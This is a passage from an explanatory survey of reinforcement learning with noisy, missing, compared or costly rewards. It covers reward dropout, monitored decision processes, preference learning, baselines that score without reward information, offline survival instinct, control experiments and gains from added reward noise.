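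The estimator helped less than it did under Gaussian noise. On the robots, it made little difference on average up to 80% dropout and clearly helped only at 90% and above. On Reacher, it made results worse at every level except 95%. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble learning from data with mostly zero rewards.

### Why dropout does less harm than Gaussian noise

This is partly because the noise was smaller. On HalfCheetah, the mean squared error at 90% dropout was about a fifth of that at σ = 0.1. But dropout also shrinks the reward, so it is fairer to compare noise levels with similar ratios of noise to reward. That ratio is 3 at 90% dropout, and the following Gaussian levels come closest to it.

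| Task | Gaussian noise | Ratio | Retained, Gaussian | Retained, 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | σ = 0.2 | 3–4 | 37% | 91% |
| Hopper | σ = 0.4 | 2.7–3.0 | 45% | 55% |
| Walker2d | σ = 0.4 | 3.1–3.7 | 17% | 29% |
| Reacher | σ = 0.4 | 2.2–2.4 | 38% | 75% |

Once their ratios matched, dropout and Gaussian noise did roughly similar harm on Hopper and Walker2d, but dropout still did much less harm on HalfCheetah and Reacher, probably because its errors are proportional to the reward. As a Reacher agent's arm gets closer to the target, its penalties shrink, and so do the errors from dropping them, while Gaussian noise stays the same size and hides the last improvements. On Hopper and Walker2d, dropping the constant reward for staying upright adds noise however well or badly the robot moves.

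In Atari games, dropout has a further advantage because most rewards are already zero, and replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. Noise therefore can't build up over the long stretches between points, and every point the agent sees is real. Suppose an action earns a rare reward of 1 with a small probability q, and another action earns it slightly more often, by δ. The number of samples needed to tell them apart is roughly proportional to:

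variance / gap² ≈ (1 − ε) q / [(1 − ε) δ]² = q / [(1 − ε) δ²]

Dropping a fraction ε of rewards multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − ε), which is 4 at 75% dropout and 10 at 90%. With the same play, an agent sees about as many points in ten million steps at 75% dropout as in 2.5 million clean steps. This slows learning considerably, which also lowers a score averaged over all of training. The smaller rewards may also harm A2C in another way, because it usually adds a fixed bonus for random behaviour. When the average reward falls to a quarter, that bonus counts for four times as much relative to the reward.

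Dropout leaves the best policy unchanged only if it affects all rewards equally. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 0.8, but a faulty sensor misses half of the rewards for the first. The observed averages are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. Recording missing rewards as zero is even more misleading when the true rewards are negative, because an action whose penalty is missing looks harmless.

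### Missing rewards marked as missing

An agent that can tell a missing reward from a reward of zero can use what it learned from the rewards it saw. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a reward function in some settings, such as a laboratory with extra sensors, but not in others. The agent learns in the settings with rewards, infers a reward function from its own behaviour there, and uses it to keep learning elsewhere. This generalised better than training only where rewards were available.

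Filling in missing rewards with zeros can still be a reasonable choice. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that this often worked well for agents that learn from recorded data, without any model of the reward. The agent can learn what its actions lead to from the extra data, even if the rewards are wrong. If a share f of the records for an action have labels, its average reward becomes f times the true one, as under dropout with ε = 1 − f. The method is safest when zero is the lowest possible reward and the unlabelled behaviour is mostly poor, because the zeros are then close to the true rewards. If the true rewards are penalties, zeros make the unlabelled behaviour look better than it is.

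Predicting the missing reward avoids this bias but introduces its own errors. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained DQN to control a simulated plant-watering robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one experiment, it observed its rewards only in the left half of the room. A second network, trained on those observed rewards, supplied predicted rewards in the other half.

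Across ten random seeds, the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. The network's prediction error in the half where it never saw rewards was only 1.004 times its error in the observed half. It could predict well in both because the same plants grew there.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti only in the unobserved half, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its input. It had no way to learn about the penalty, and its network wrongly treated cacti like plants.

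To address this, they trained 500 reward networks and chose a policy that does well even under the more pessimistic ones. For each policy update, they drew ten networks and averaged the five that gave the policy the lowest scores. They tested it in a garden with several unfamiliar plants in the unobserved half. With a single reward network, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8, over 30 seeds). The cautious policy cut this by 80%. Its caution did not reduce watering of ordinary plants, which rose by 17% to 30%.

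### Rewards learned from a few comparisons

Human trainers often find it easier to compare two examples of behaviour than to give each one a number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward that explained the answers, using this formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

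P = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip. The agent then trained on the predicted reward at every step.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's steps by comparing short clips of its behaviour. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents that saw the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially in most Atari games, but the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. These results show that an agent may need little reward information if a network can generalise from it.

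Comparisons can also be wrong. If a person gives the opposite answer with probability p, the chance that the label favours clip A becomes:

P̃ = p + (1 − 2p) P

The factor 1 − 2p is the same as for flipped rewards, so preferences still favor the better option on average if p is below 0.5. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming people answer at random 10% of the time. The network's predicted probability for any answer then stays above zero, and a single mistake has less influence on the network.

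*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for testing this kind of tolerance. Because real people are too slow for repeated experiments, it uses simulated teachers with various irrationalities, including one that flips a share of its preferences. It measures both an agent's performance and its robustness to such teachers. A later method, *RIME* (2024), filters out comparisons that strongly contradict its current reward model. Such filters work only if the model is already accurate enough to detect mistaken preferences, and a majority vote over flipped rewards has the same weakness.

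### Paying to see the reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at each step whether to pay a fixed cost c to see its reward. It still earns the rewards it does not see, and it aims to maximise the total true reward minus the total cost of looking. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial in which measuring each patient's outcome requires an expensive test.

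In a bandit where observing the reward has a cost, the best strategy is to observe it for some number of rounds and then never again. An agent that skips an observation learns nothing, so it enters the next round with the same information but fewer rounds in which to use it, which makes observing even less worthwhile than when the agent skipped it. This reasoning assumes that the reward distributions stay the same, since an agent that had stopped observing would not notice a later change.

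It can even be rational never to observe rewards. In a small example, an agent has 10,000 rounds and knows that one of two arms pays 0.1 more than the other, but not which. Each reward has noise with σ = 1, and each observation costs c. Observing each arm 200 times raises the agent's chance of picking the better arm from 50% to 84%, which is worth about 0.034 per round, or about 330 over the remaining 9,600 rounds. At c = 0.5, the 400 observations cost 200, so they are worthwhile. At c = 2, they cost 800, which is more than they gain, but observing each arm only 12 times is still worthwhile because it costs 48 and raises the chance of picking the better arm to about 60%, which is worth about 97. At c = 50, observing each arm once costs 100 and is worth only about 28, and each further observation adds less, so the agent does better by guessing.

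This value is hard to calculate in advance. An agent that considers only its next observation will usually stop observing too early, because a single observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Optimism, the usual way to encourage exploration, doesn't help either. An optimistic agent picks the option with the highest plausible value, and pulling an arm without paying to see its reward always looks better by c than pulling it and paying. Telling similar arms apart also loses more than in an ordinary bandit. Trying a slightly worse arm normally loses only the small gap between the arms, but here each test loses at least c, so the worst-case regret grows as n^(2/3) over n rounds instead of n^(1/2).

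Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks several steps ahead. The agent estimates the number of observations m it would need to change its mind about the best arm, and pays only if:

c × m < α × (expected regret if it committed to the current best arm now)

Here α controls how readily the agent chooses to observe the reward. In tests with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, the rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more robust to changes in cost.

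In tasks with several states, the agent also has to choose which states' rewards to observe. If every route passes through a state, its reward cannot affect the choice of route, so observing it is not worth the cost. Krueger and colleagues built a "long-Y" task, a corridor that forks at the end, in which only the rewards in the last two states are worth observing. Agents that estimated the value of each reward separately did best on this task. On a ten-state chain with a reward at the end, they made too many observations and did worse than agents that used simulations to decide how often to observe. When the cost was high, agents that never observed rewards did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

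*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) connects the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, which treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so the agent can plan to gain information as it plans any other move. The paper also describes "Early Fork", the opposite of the long-Y task. Its paths split at the start, so every later reward affects which first choice is best, and the agent should observe rewards everywhere.

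### Monitored decision processes

In a simple case, the agent gives up a fixed amount of reward to see the true reward immediately. In other cases it must do more, as when a household robot has to wait until its owner comes home or switch on a camera in another room. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe such tasks with two linked processes. The environment produces the true reward r_E. The monitor determines whether the agent sees it, and has its own states, actions and reward r_M, which is often negative. The agent has to maximise r_E + r_M, including every r_E it does not see.

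One example has three states in a row, A, B and C. Going from A to B and back gives rewards of −10 and +2, while going from B to C and back gives −1 and +1. The agent can look at each reward for free. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can look only at the +2 and conclude that the loop through A earns 2, when it loses 8. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 is also misleading, because both loops then appear to earn 0.

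Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning on 3 × 3 grids. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. The second and third grids also had cells with a penalty of 10. In the third, the agent had to push a button to switch monitoring on or off. Each version settled on the same policy in all 100 seeds within 10,000 steps.

| Treatment of an unseen reward | Simple grid | With penalties | With button |
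|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Skip the update | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Separate values for r_E and r_M, added together | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Separate values, with r_E given priority | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Predict it from past observations | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

Monitoring revealed the reward but incurred a deduction. The agent that counted unseen rewards as zero walked through penalty cells unmonitored and used monitoring only when it reached the goal. The agent that skipped updates when it saw no reward used monitoring at every step in the first two grids, because it never learned the value of acting unmonitored. The agent that added two separate sets of values failed in one corner of the button grid. One set favoured the safe route and the other favoured the quickest way to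 end the deductions, and their sum sent the agent into a wall.

The successful agent kept a running average of the rewards observed for each state and action, like the simplest form of the reward estimator. Once the average was accurate, the agent stopped choosing to observe rewards and still avoided the penalties. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if the agent can eventually see every reward and the monitor never shows a false one. An agent that always saw its rewards learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

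Mohammedalamen and Bowling found a similar result with DQN when their robot could monitor its reward for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The version with a reward network learned to stop monitoring and came close to the best possible score. The version that counted unseen rewards as zero always monitored, and the one that skipped them monitored only when watering. This reverses the pattern in the small grids, perhaps because a neural network's estimates for monitored actions also affect its estimates for unmonitored ones.

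A reward model helps little if the agent never collects the observations needed to train it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a costly button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are very valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. It sees no reward, has no reason to lower its estimate, and does the same thing in every episode.

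Their solution separates exploration from rewards. The agent regularly travels to the combination of state and action it has tried least, using separate values that measure only how quickly it can get there. It eventually pushes the button and sees both coins. In tests with 100 seeds and five kinds of monitor, this was the only one of six exploration methods that found the best policy in most runs on every task. Optimistic agents settled on poor policies even with a monitor that hid non-zero rewards at random half the time.

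*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with rewards that the agent can never see. In some episodes the agent tries to observe rewards it has not yet seen, and in the rest it maximises its return while assuming that any unseen reward is the worst possible. The share of episodes used for looking shrinks over time, so the agent does not search forever for rewards that no monitor will show.

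In one test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time even when switched on, and never showed them in certain cells. The agent still learned to reach the goal and avoid those cells, but it took much longer than with a reliable monitor. This is consistent with a bound on the number of poor decisions that grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. 1/ρ is the same factor as the 1/(1 − ε) for dropout, and it equals 20 at 5% visibility. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

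Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new agent beat the one from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 and matched it in the other five. When some rewards always stay hidden, part of the advantage comes from the agents' different starting assumptions. The older agent began with random guesses about rewards and never corrected those it could not check. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older agent would also eventually find the right policy if it started with pessimistic guesses. In the test with the 5% monitor, pessimism was correct because the hidden cells carried the worst possible reward, −10, but the new agent would also have avoided those cells if their reward had been high.

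## Good scores with little or no informative reward

An agent trained on damaged rewards can score well for reasons unrelated to those rewards. Some games give points to any player who stays alive, and some datasets contain so much good play that an agent can score well by copying it. The retained score does not rule out these explanations, because its zero point is random play, and an agent can often do much better than that without any reward information.

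Suppose a game has rewards of 0 and 1, and noise flips each one half the time. The observed reward then contains no information about points, but its average of 0.5 per step still gives the agent a reason to stay alive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the agent survives by returning the ball, which also scores points. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout.

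### Repeating a single action

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard Atari test software, includes two simple baselines. One repeats a single joystick action for the whole game, and the other does the same but occasionally takes a random action. The paper reports results for the best-scoring action, so the true score is used only to choose which action to repeat.

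In 15 of 55 games, one of these baselines or random play beat all five learning agents in the study. Those agents predate deep reinforcement learning, but some of the baseline scores are high even by later standards. In Centipede, repeating one action scored 16,527 points and random play scored 2,805. Double DQN with clipped rewards scored 5,409 in van Hasselt and colleagues' comparison, although the testing rules differed. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, repeating one action scored 21 points and random play scored none, presumably because the chicken only has to keep walking forward. In Tennis, repeating one action scored 0 and random play lost 24 points, probably because a player who never serves cannot lose a point.

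These baselines change what some of the noise results mean. The table shows the better of the two on the retained-score scale for A2C, using the clean and random-play scores from Romoff and colleagues.

| Game | Better baseline, points | Baseline, share of A2C's clean improvement | A2C at σ = 0.4, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 996 | 36% | 3% |
| Seaquest | 451 | 29% | 7% |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 25% | 15% |
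| Breakout | 3 | 1% | 2% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 0% | 6% |
| Pong | −20.8 | 0% | 1% |

In Space Invaders, an agent that never looks at the screen can get 25%, so A2C's 15% need not reflect learning. The comparison is rough, because A2C's scores include its early training and the baselines played games of at most five minutes. In Breakout, Q\*bert and Pong, the baselines do at most slightly better than random play, so a high score under noise is stronger evidence of learning in these games.

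### Memorising a sequence of actions

The original Atari software is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute stores the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. It uses the true rewards but does not learn how to react to new situations.

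The paper introduces sticky actions to test whether an agent depends on exact repetition. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new one. The table compares the Brute with DQN after 50 million frames. The random-play scores come from the 2012 paper.

| Game | Random play | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
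| Asterix | 288 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. When sticky actions were added, its scores fell to about the level of random play in all five games, while DQN's hardly changed. *Dopamine* (2018), a software library for DQN-style agents, uses sticky actions by default. They usually lower scores in Dopamine, but DQN and its successor Rainbow still learn.

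A deterministic environment could also make an agent look more tolerant of reward noise than it is. If an agent can replay the same sequence of actions 100 times, averaging the results cuts the noise in its total reward to a tenth, even if the agent cannot generalise. Sticky actions make exact repeats rare, so a noise experiment that uses them is a better test of learning.

### Searching through random networks

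*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested random search as a baseline for a genetic algorithm. Random search generates networks with random weights, lets each one play, and keeps the one with the highest score. No network learns from a reward. Each search used about a billion frames of play. The table compares random search with the baselines from 2012 and with DQN.

| Game | Random play | Better one-action baseline | Random search | DQN |
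|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 70 | 175 | 1,164 | 797 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 488 | 163 |
| Gravitar | 205 | 106 | 431 | 473 |
| Kangaroo | 44 | 498 | 1,099 | 7,259 |
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 1,197 | 4,359 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 451 | 503 | 5,861 |
| Enduro | 0 | 26 | 36 | 729 |
| Atlantis | 33,058 | 12,089 | 26,371 | 279,987 |

Random search beat DQN in three of 13 games, including Skiing, and A3C in six. These are not strict comparisons, because DQN was trained on only 200 million frames and A3C's scores come from games with different starting positions.

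In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and earns a large reward for entering it. One random network crossed the floes three times, finished the igloo, went straight in, and did the same on the next level, scoring 3,620. Such and colleagues retested it from 200 different starts and got a median of 3,170, so its high score was not just due to a lucky sequence of actions.

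A likely reason is that a fixed network responds the same way to similar screens. It can therefore keep jumping in one direction until the situation changes, while independent random actions mostly cancel out. If a game rewards some simple, consistent behavior, a search through enough networks will find one that produces it.

The search needs very little reward information, because it uses only one number per game. Noise with σ = 4 points on each of 5,000 steps would change a game's total by about 280 points, which is small next to 3,620. An experimenter who trains on useless rewards and reports the best true score, whether from many agents or from different moments in a single training run, is also doing a small random search.

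### Agents driven only by curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained PPO on 48 Atari games without showing it any points. Instead, a second network f predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the prediction error:

curiosity reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and φ turns an image into a shorter list of features. The agent gets more reward where it cannot yet predict the results of its actions. As those results become predictable, the reward shrinks and the agent has to look elsewhere for more.

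Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each game from the agent, because that signal would reveal something about the true reward. The agent saw a death as another change of screen. It still learned to avoid dying in many games, because dying sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict.

The curious agent outscored random play in 75% of the games when it used features from a network trained to infer the agent's actions, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. The paper shows results for individual games only as curves, averaged over three seeds. Random play is also a weak baseline, as the constant-action scores show. However, Burda and colleagues report that some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on points.

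Breakout suits curiosity particularly well because each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern less familiar. The agent finds new screens by breaking bricks, which also earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that many games work this way because designers use new scenery and challenges to lead players forward. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent with a larger training batch discovered 11 levels.

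In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score stopped improving, because it learned to keep the rally going instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

Meaningless novelty can also distract a curious agent. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also received a reward for reaching the goal, but it learned much more slowly with the television there.

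### Survival instinct in recorded data

Offline agents, which learn only from recorded behaviour, can learn a lot from the behaviour itself, as they do when zeros replace missing rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in the data, using three kinds of false label: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

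They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and cover Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "expert" data from a well-trained one. "Medium-replay" data come from many policies in one training run. The table gives scores for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be pessimistic about actions missing from the data. Scores are scaled so that random play gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions.

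| Dataset | Data average | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
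| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC scored over 90 with every kind of false reward label, far above both the data average and behaviour cloning. Even rewarding the opposite of the task did not hurt its performance.

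Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with limited data. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as potentially terrible. If all recorded rewards are zero, it values every policy that stays within the recorded situations at 0 and gives every policy that leaves them a lower estimate. The agent therefore learns to stay within the data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so the agent can stay within the data only by remaining upright.

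Negated rewards lower the value of staying, but the agent can estimate an even lower value for leaving. If the lowest observed reward is −3 per step and γ = 0.99, receiving it forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.99) = −300. The ATAC settings let value targets fall to twice that, −600, so the agent can still prefer to stay.

Survival produces a good score only if the policies that survive are good. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d data, longer episodes also have higher true returns. With expert data, the agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data have this kind of helpful bias. The proof assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do.

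#### Where the survival instinct fails

HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so survival does not favour running fast. On the medium data, ATAC with false reward labels did no better than an agent that copies the data. On the medium-expert data, it did much worse than with true rewards, because the dataset contains both slow and fast running and an agent can stay close to the data with either. The medium-replay data cause a similar problem for Hopper and Walker2d, since there are many ways to survive and only the true reward identifies the best. A more varied dataset can therefore make an agent more dependent on correct rewards.

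Other algorithms gave less consistent results. CQL, a widely used offline method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2d data with true rewards and 2.0 with zeros, but the false labels may not have caused the drop. When Li and colleagues used false labels, they also removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data, because the agent could otherwise treat falling as part of the data. With those steps removed, CQL scored only 2.1 even with true rewards.

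Removing the final steps of falls from the data also helps explain why ATAC appeared to do better with false rewards than with true ones on the random Hopper data. With true rewards, the removal raised its score from 5.6 to 18.8, close to its scores with zero and random rewards.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose settings. For each dataset and each kind of label, they tried up to four combinations and kept the one with the best true score. They then ran it with ten new seeds, so the final scores are not just lucky runs. However, an engineer without the true reward could not have chosen the settings this way.

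#### Tests on other tasks

Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like open a door or push an object. For each task, they recorded ten runs of a competent hand-written controller and 100 runs with random errors added to its actions. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with true rewards, 72% with zeros and 71% with negated rewards. Behaviour cloning also reached 71%, so even correct rewards added little on average. One exception was inserting an object into a hole, where ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with true rewards but 36% with zeros.

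These results depend on a change to the tasks. Li and colleagues ended each episode when the arm succeeded, and the algorithm treated success as a state in which it could stay forever. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps, so they appeared to lead outside the data. In the original Meta-World, successful and failed runs are equally long, and Li and colleagues say its data generally lack this bias.

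Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found that many offline tasks hardly need rewards. They used AWR, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action has the same weight and AWR becomes behaviour cloning. On the medium HalfCheetah data, AWR scored 4,096 with true rewards and 3,898 with zero rewards, so it kept about 95% of its improvement over random actions.

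They also replaced every reward with the dataset's average. This scored higher than zero rewards on all five Hopper datasets (130 versus 29 on the random data, for example). A constant reward is the same at every step, but when episodes can end early, it gives the agent a reason to keep going. Each score comes from only three seeds, so the individual differences are uncertain, but they are all in the same direction.

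### The control experiment

To find out how much an agent learned from noisy rewards, an experimenter needs to train the same agent on rewards that contain no information about the task. The score of that control can then replace random play in the retained score:

informed share = (score with noise − control score) / (clean score − control score)

Suppose ATAC scored 45 on the medium HalfCheetah data with noisy rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0, it would have kept 88% of its clean score of 51.2. But it scored 43.1 when every reward was replaced with zero. Its informed share, the fraction it kept of the gain from clean rewards over zero rewards, would therefore be (45 − 43.1)/(51.2 − 43.1), or 23%, and most of the apparent robustness would come from the data.

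Two kinds of experimental control are useful. Setting every reward to zero removes all reward information, including any incentive to survive. Shuffling the rewards keeps their values but randomizes their order, so the agent still sees their average and variance. If an agent does better with shuffled rewards than with zeros, the average reward is probably affecting how long its episodes last. If it does better with noisy rewards than with shuffled ones, it has learned which situations or actions earn more.

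CartPole shows why tests with shuffled rewards and with zero rewards are both necessary. Every true reward is +1, so an agent with shuffled rewards would learn as well as one with clean rewards. Shuffling wouldn't affect learning after random sign flips either, because the observed rewards have the same distribution at every step. An agent with zero rewards, however, would have nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues' DQN balanced the pole for 173 steps with 30% of signs flipped. It coped with variance around a positive average reward, but it never had to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

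An agent that learns by acting has no complete list of rewards to shuffle in advance, so the experimenter can record the observed rewards from a finished noisy run and give them to a new agent in random order. The shuffle should mix rewards across episodes, because otherwise each episode keeps its true total and the agent can still learn which episodes went well. This control also needs the same number of seeds and the same tuning as the noisy agent.

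Li and colleagues ran the zero-reward control in their offline tests, and their random labels work much like shuffled rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown tested zero rewards and a constant reward. Romoff and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report no such control in their noise experiments, although they could have run one by turning up the noise. Dropout at ε = 1 gives zero rewards, but Romoff and colleagues stopped at 0.95. Two-valued rewards lose all information at a flip rate of 0.5, and Wang and colleagues tested 0.3 and 0.7. When noise scatters rewards evenly among sixteen intervals, they lose all information at a rate of 0.94, but Chen and colleagues stopped at 0.7.

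The missing control matters less for the HalfCheetah results than for the Hopper results. In HalfCheetah, survival cannot raise the score, and these agents had no recorded data to copy, so PPO's score of 2,453 at σ = 2 is good evidence that it learned from noisy rewards. In Hopper, the reward for staying upright could account for all of PPO's score of 844 at σ = 0.4.

### Tasks that need the reward

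A noise experiment is most informative on a task where agents without useful rewards do badly. Pong is a good choice because repeating one action loses nearly every point, and curiosity-driven agents play long rallies instead of winning. Atlantis is another, because repeated actions, random search and curiosity all did poorly there, while DQN scored about 280,000. In Enduro, a racing game, random search reached 36 points and DQN 729. In Seaquest, random search reached 503 and DQN 5,861, so high scores are informative, but a score of a few hundred is weak evidence that an agent learned from its rewards.

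Among the offline tasks, Shin, Dragan and Brown found the clearest need for rewards in Maze2D, where a ball has to reach a fixed target. In the recorded data the ball travels to random places, so copying its movements does not lead to the target. In the medium-sized maze, AWR scored 134.6 with true rewards and 34.5 with every reward set to zero, while random actions scored 44.8. In a traffic simulation with random data, AWR scored 160.3 with true rewards and 85.6 with zero rewards, while random actions scored 117.0.

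## When added reward noise improved performance

Several studies report agents that scored higher with noise in their rewards than without it. Some researchers found this by chance when testing robustness, while others add noise deliberately to make agents try more varied behaviour. Results with deliberate noise are a poor guide to how well an agent would cope with a faulty sensor, because the designer chooses the size of the noise and can remove it before training ends.

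### Gains found by accident

The clearest case is PPO on Hopper in Chen and colleagues' experiments. PPO averaged 2,123 with clean rewards and 2,699 over the three levels of Gaussian noise, a 27% increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The noisy averages have standard errors of at most 127. The table of clean scores doesn't include standard errors, but even if the clean average had a standard error of 200, the gap would be 2.7 combined standard errors. PPO also scored at least 2,434 on Hopper in all eight random-replacement conditions, and in all six conditions that moved 10% or 30% of rewards to a wrong interval. However, all these comparisons use the same clean average, so if it is too low, every noisy condition looks better than it should.

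The agents trained with clean rewards may have got stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse. A Hopper robot that stands still earns about 1,000 per episode, and small changes to its balance can make it fall. If stuck runs scored 1,000 and successful ones 2,800, the two averages would mean that 38% of runs got stuck with clean rewards and 6% with noise. The published averages don't show whether the runs split this way.

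The agent trained on clean rewards may also have had unsuitable settings. Chen and colleagues used the same PPO settings for all four robots. PPO code usually divides advantages by their standard deviation, so noise shrinks the part that comes from the task. If noise and task contribute equally to the variance, that part falls to 71% of its former size, which resembles a lower learning rate. If the learning rate was too high for Hopper, lowering it might help as much as noise did. Two other methods also improved PPO when rewards were clean, raising its score to 2,689 with the reward estimator and 2,754 with GDRC. However, both methods replace the true reward with slightly wrong predictions, so they may have added mild noise themselves.

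The other robots had no similar gain. HalfCheetah scored higher at σ = 1 than without added noise, but the difference was within two standard errors.

Romoff and colleagues found the opposite on Hopper, where PPO lost more than half of its score as σ rose to 0.4. Most of their noise levels were much larger relative to the rewards than Chen and colleagues' noise. But σ = 0.1, which is comparable to that noise on Hopper, also lowered the plain agent's score on Hopper and in their nine other tasks. Any benefit from noise on Hopper therefore seems to depend on the PPO code, its settings or the length of training.

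In one of their dropout results, PPO on HalfCheetah scored higher with 60% of rewards removed than with none removed. But the score of PPO with the extra reward-prediction task fell from 1,463 to 1,222, so the gain was most likely due to chance.

Wang and colleagues noticed that agents with corrected noisy rewards sometimes learned faster than agents with true rewards, mainly in CartPole under slight noise. They conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias causes "implicit exploration". Their version of CartPole caps scores at 200, so the advantage there is in speed or stability. They show the advantage only in learning curves and give no scores for agents with true rewards. Their DQN agents chose actions randomly, with probabilities that depended on the differences between Q-values. Errors in the estimated confusion matrix change the scale of the rewards, and therefore how randomly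 such an agent acts. Retuning this randomness for the agent with true rewards might remove the advantage.

### Random Reward Perturbation

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add noise deliberately and reduce it during training. Their method, RRP, gives the agent this reward at step t:

r̃ = r + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(t)

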